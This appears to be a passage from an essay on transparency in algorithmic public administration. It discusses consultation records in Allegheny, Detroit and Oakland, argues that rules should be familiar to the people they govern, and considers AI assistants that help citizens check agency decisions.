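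Officials often object that people will game a system they understand, and the British guidance lets public bodies withhold details for this reason. The Kenyan experiment with phone-based payments justifies some caution. But the danger depends on what people can fake. Nobody could have hidden earnings from Robodebt by learning its formula. A claimant can't change her age after reading that a model wrongly flags older people, so secrecy about error rates is harder to defend than secrecy about a formula.

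Openness can also conflict with privacy. If an access log lets a woman see which clinic has opened her file, a controlling partner who knows her password can see it too. Data that companies release for research can also reach people outside the research. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on up to 87 million Facebook users that an academic had collected through an app. This is a good reason for regulators to vet researchers, though vetting also gives regulators a say in who may examine the platforms.

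### What agencies write down when the public speaks

When citizens tell an agency what they think of its system, officials have to record what they said. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this record is itself a state simplification. Agencies decide in advance what to write down, such as the number of meetings and the concerns people raised about data security. The record includes input that fits these categories but tends to leave out demands not to use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap.

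The two researchers examined 22 documents about three American cases. For each document, they noted whether it quoted people or only counted them, what it called their input, how it justified decisions, where it placed the public's views, and which of people's statements elsewhere it left out. Both coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they had agreed.

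In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a model to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. A public information sheet calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings. A separate evaluation shows that the "stakeholders" were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that families with case files took part, and no official response to the objection that the model treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment.

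In 2020, Detroit residents told the city council that police facial recognition was racially biased, but the council extended the contract. A later ordinance requires a hearing and a vote before the police can adopt new surveillance technology, but it exempts emergencies and lets the police define them.

Pandey and Saxena consider Oakland, California, a partial escape from the trap. The city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a citizens' commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission is independent of the police, who must report every year. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested.

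The evidence from Allegheny is fairly strong, because one official document shows what another left out. Detroit is a weaker case. Pandey and Saxena's account of the council meeting comes from a radio station's news report, so some of the omissions may be the reporter's. The council also heard its critics and outvoted them, which is different from failing to record what they said.

Three cases can show that agencies sometimes filter public input this way, but not how often. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that all three come from American places with organised opposition. They say that one consultation that produced real accountability without outside legal authority would refute their argument, and that they found none in the studies they reviewed. Oakland had both a stronger law and years of political organising, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

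### Rules that people can learn

British drivers know that they will normally lose their licence if they get 12 penalty points within three years, and they can act on this without reading the statute. A claimant can't learn a risk score this way if the supplier retrains the model every month, even if the agency publishes every version. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that rules therefore must be familiar as well as public, so that people can recognise them and predict what will happen.

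Abiri proposes that agencies publish plain-language rulebooks with stable categories, announce important changes in advance and explain how new categories correspond to old ones. He also wants them to give reasons in forms that a country's people already trust, such as written rulings or public hearings. His test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what an automated tool does and predict its results well enough to act.

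Familiar rules have a drawback under Ashby's law. A benefit with three payment levels is easier to learn than one with twelve, but it leaves more households with the wrong amount. A simple formula can reduce this problem. "We pay the gap between your rent and a third of your income" is easy to remember, and the payment still varies with each household's circumstances.

Familiarity may also make people accept rules they ought to resist. Abiri cites a study in which the appearance of legality raised Chinese respondents' support even for online censorship. He is concerned with whether people regard power as rightful, and a government could persuade them of that by looking orderly. To guard against this, he also wants people to be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. His case for familiarity draws on political theory and research into how people respond to authority, and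 he has not tested it on an AI system.

### An assistant on the citizen's side

Citizens could leave much of the reading to AI assistants. Caputo expects AI to make it far easier for the public, courts and legislators to query large government records. An assistant could check a person's access log every night, compare a benefit letter with the regulations and draft an appeal.

A citizen can check some of this help more easily than a minister can check an AI report. The director of the rent-support agency needed interviewers to find out about the lodgers, but each tenant knows whether she has one. If her assistant reports that the agency has overstated her income, she can look at her payslips. To learn how the system treats other people, she would need a charity or union to pool many cases, and the volunteered cases would not be a random sample.

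The tenant would depend on her assistant for matters she can't check, much as the director depends on the agency's system. If the assistant and the agency's system use the same underlying model, they may misread a regulation in the same way. She may also have to give the assistant's supplier more information about herself than the agency has. And the assistant can't discover a rule or an error rate that the agency keeps secret.

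Agencies would also have to answer the assistants. If each of the 400,000 households sent one query a month and a caseworker needed 15 minutes to answer it, the agency would need about 670 caseworkers for this alone, but it has 60. It would probably let its own AI system reply. The two systems could then settle a family's rent without anyone reading the exchange. An advice charity could make this safer by regularly testing popular assistants on cases with known answers. The agency could reserve its caseworkers for tenants who say both systems got the facts wrong.
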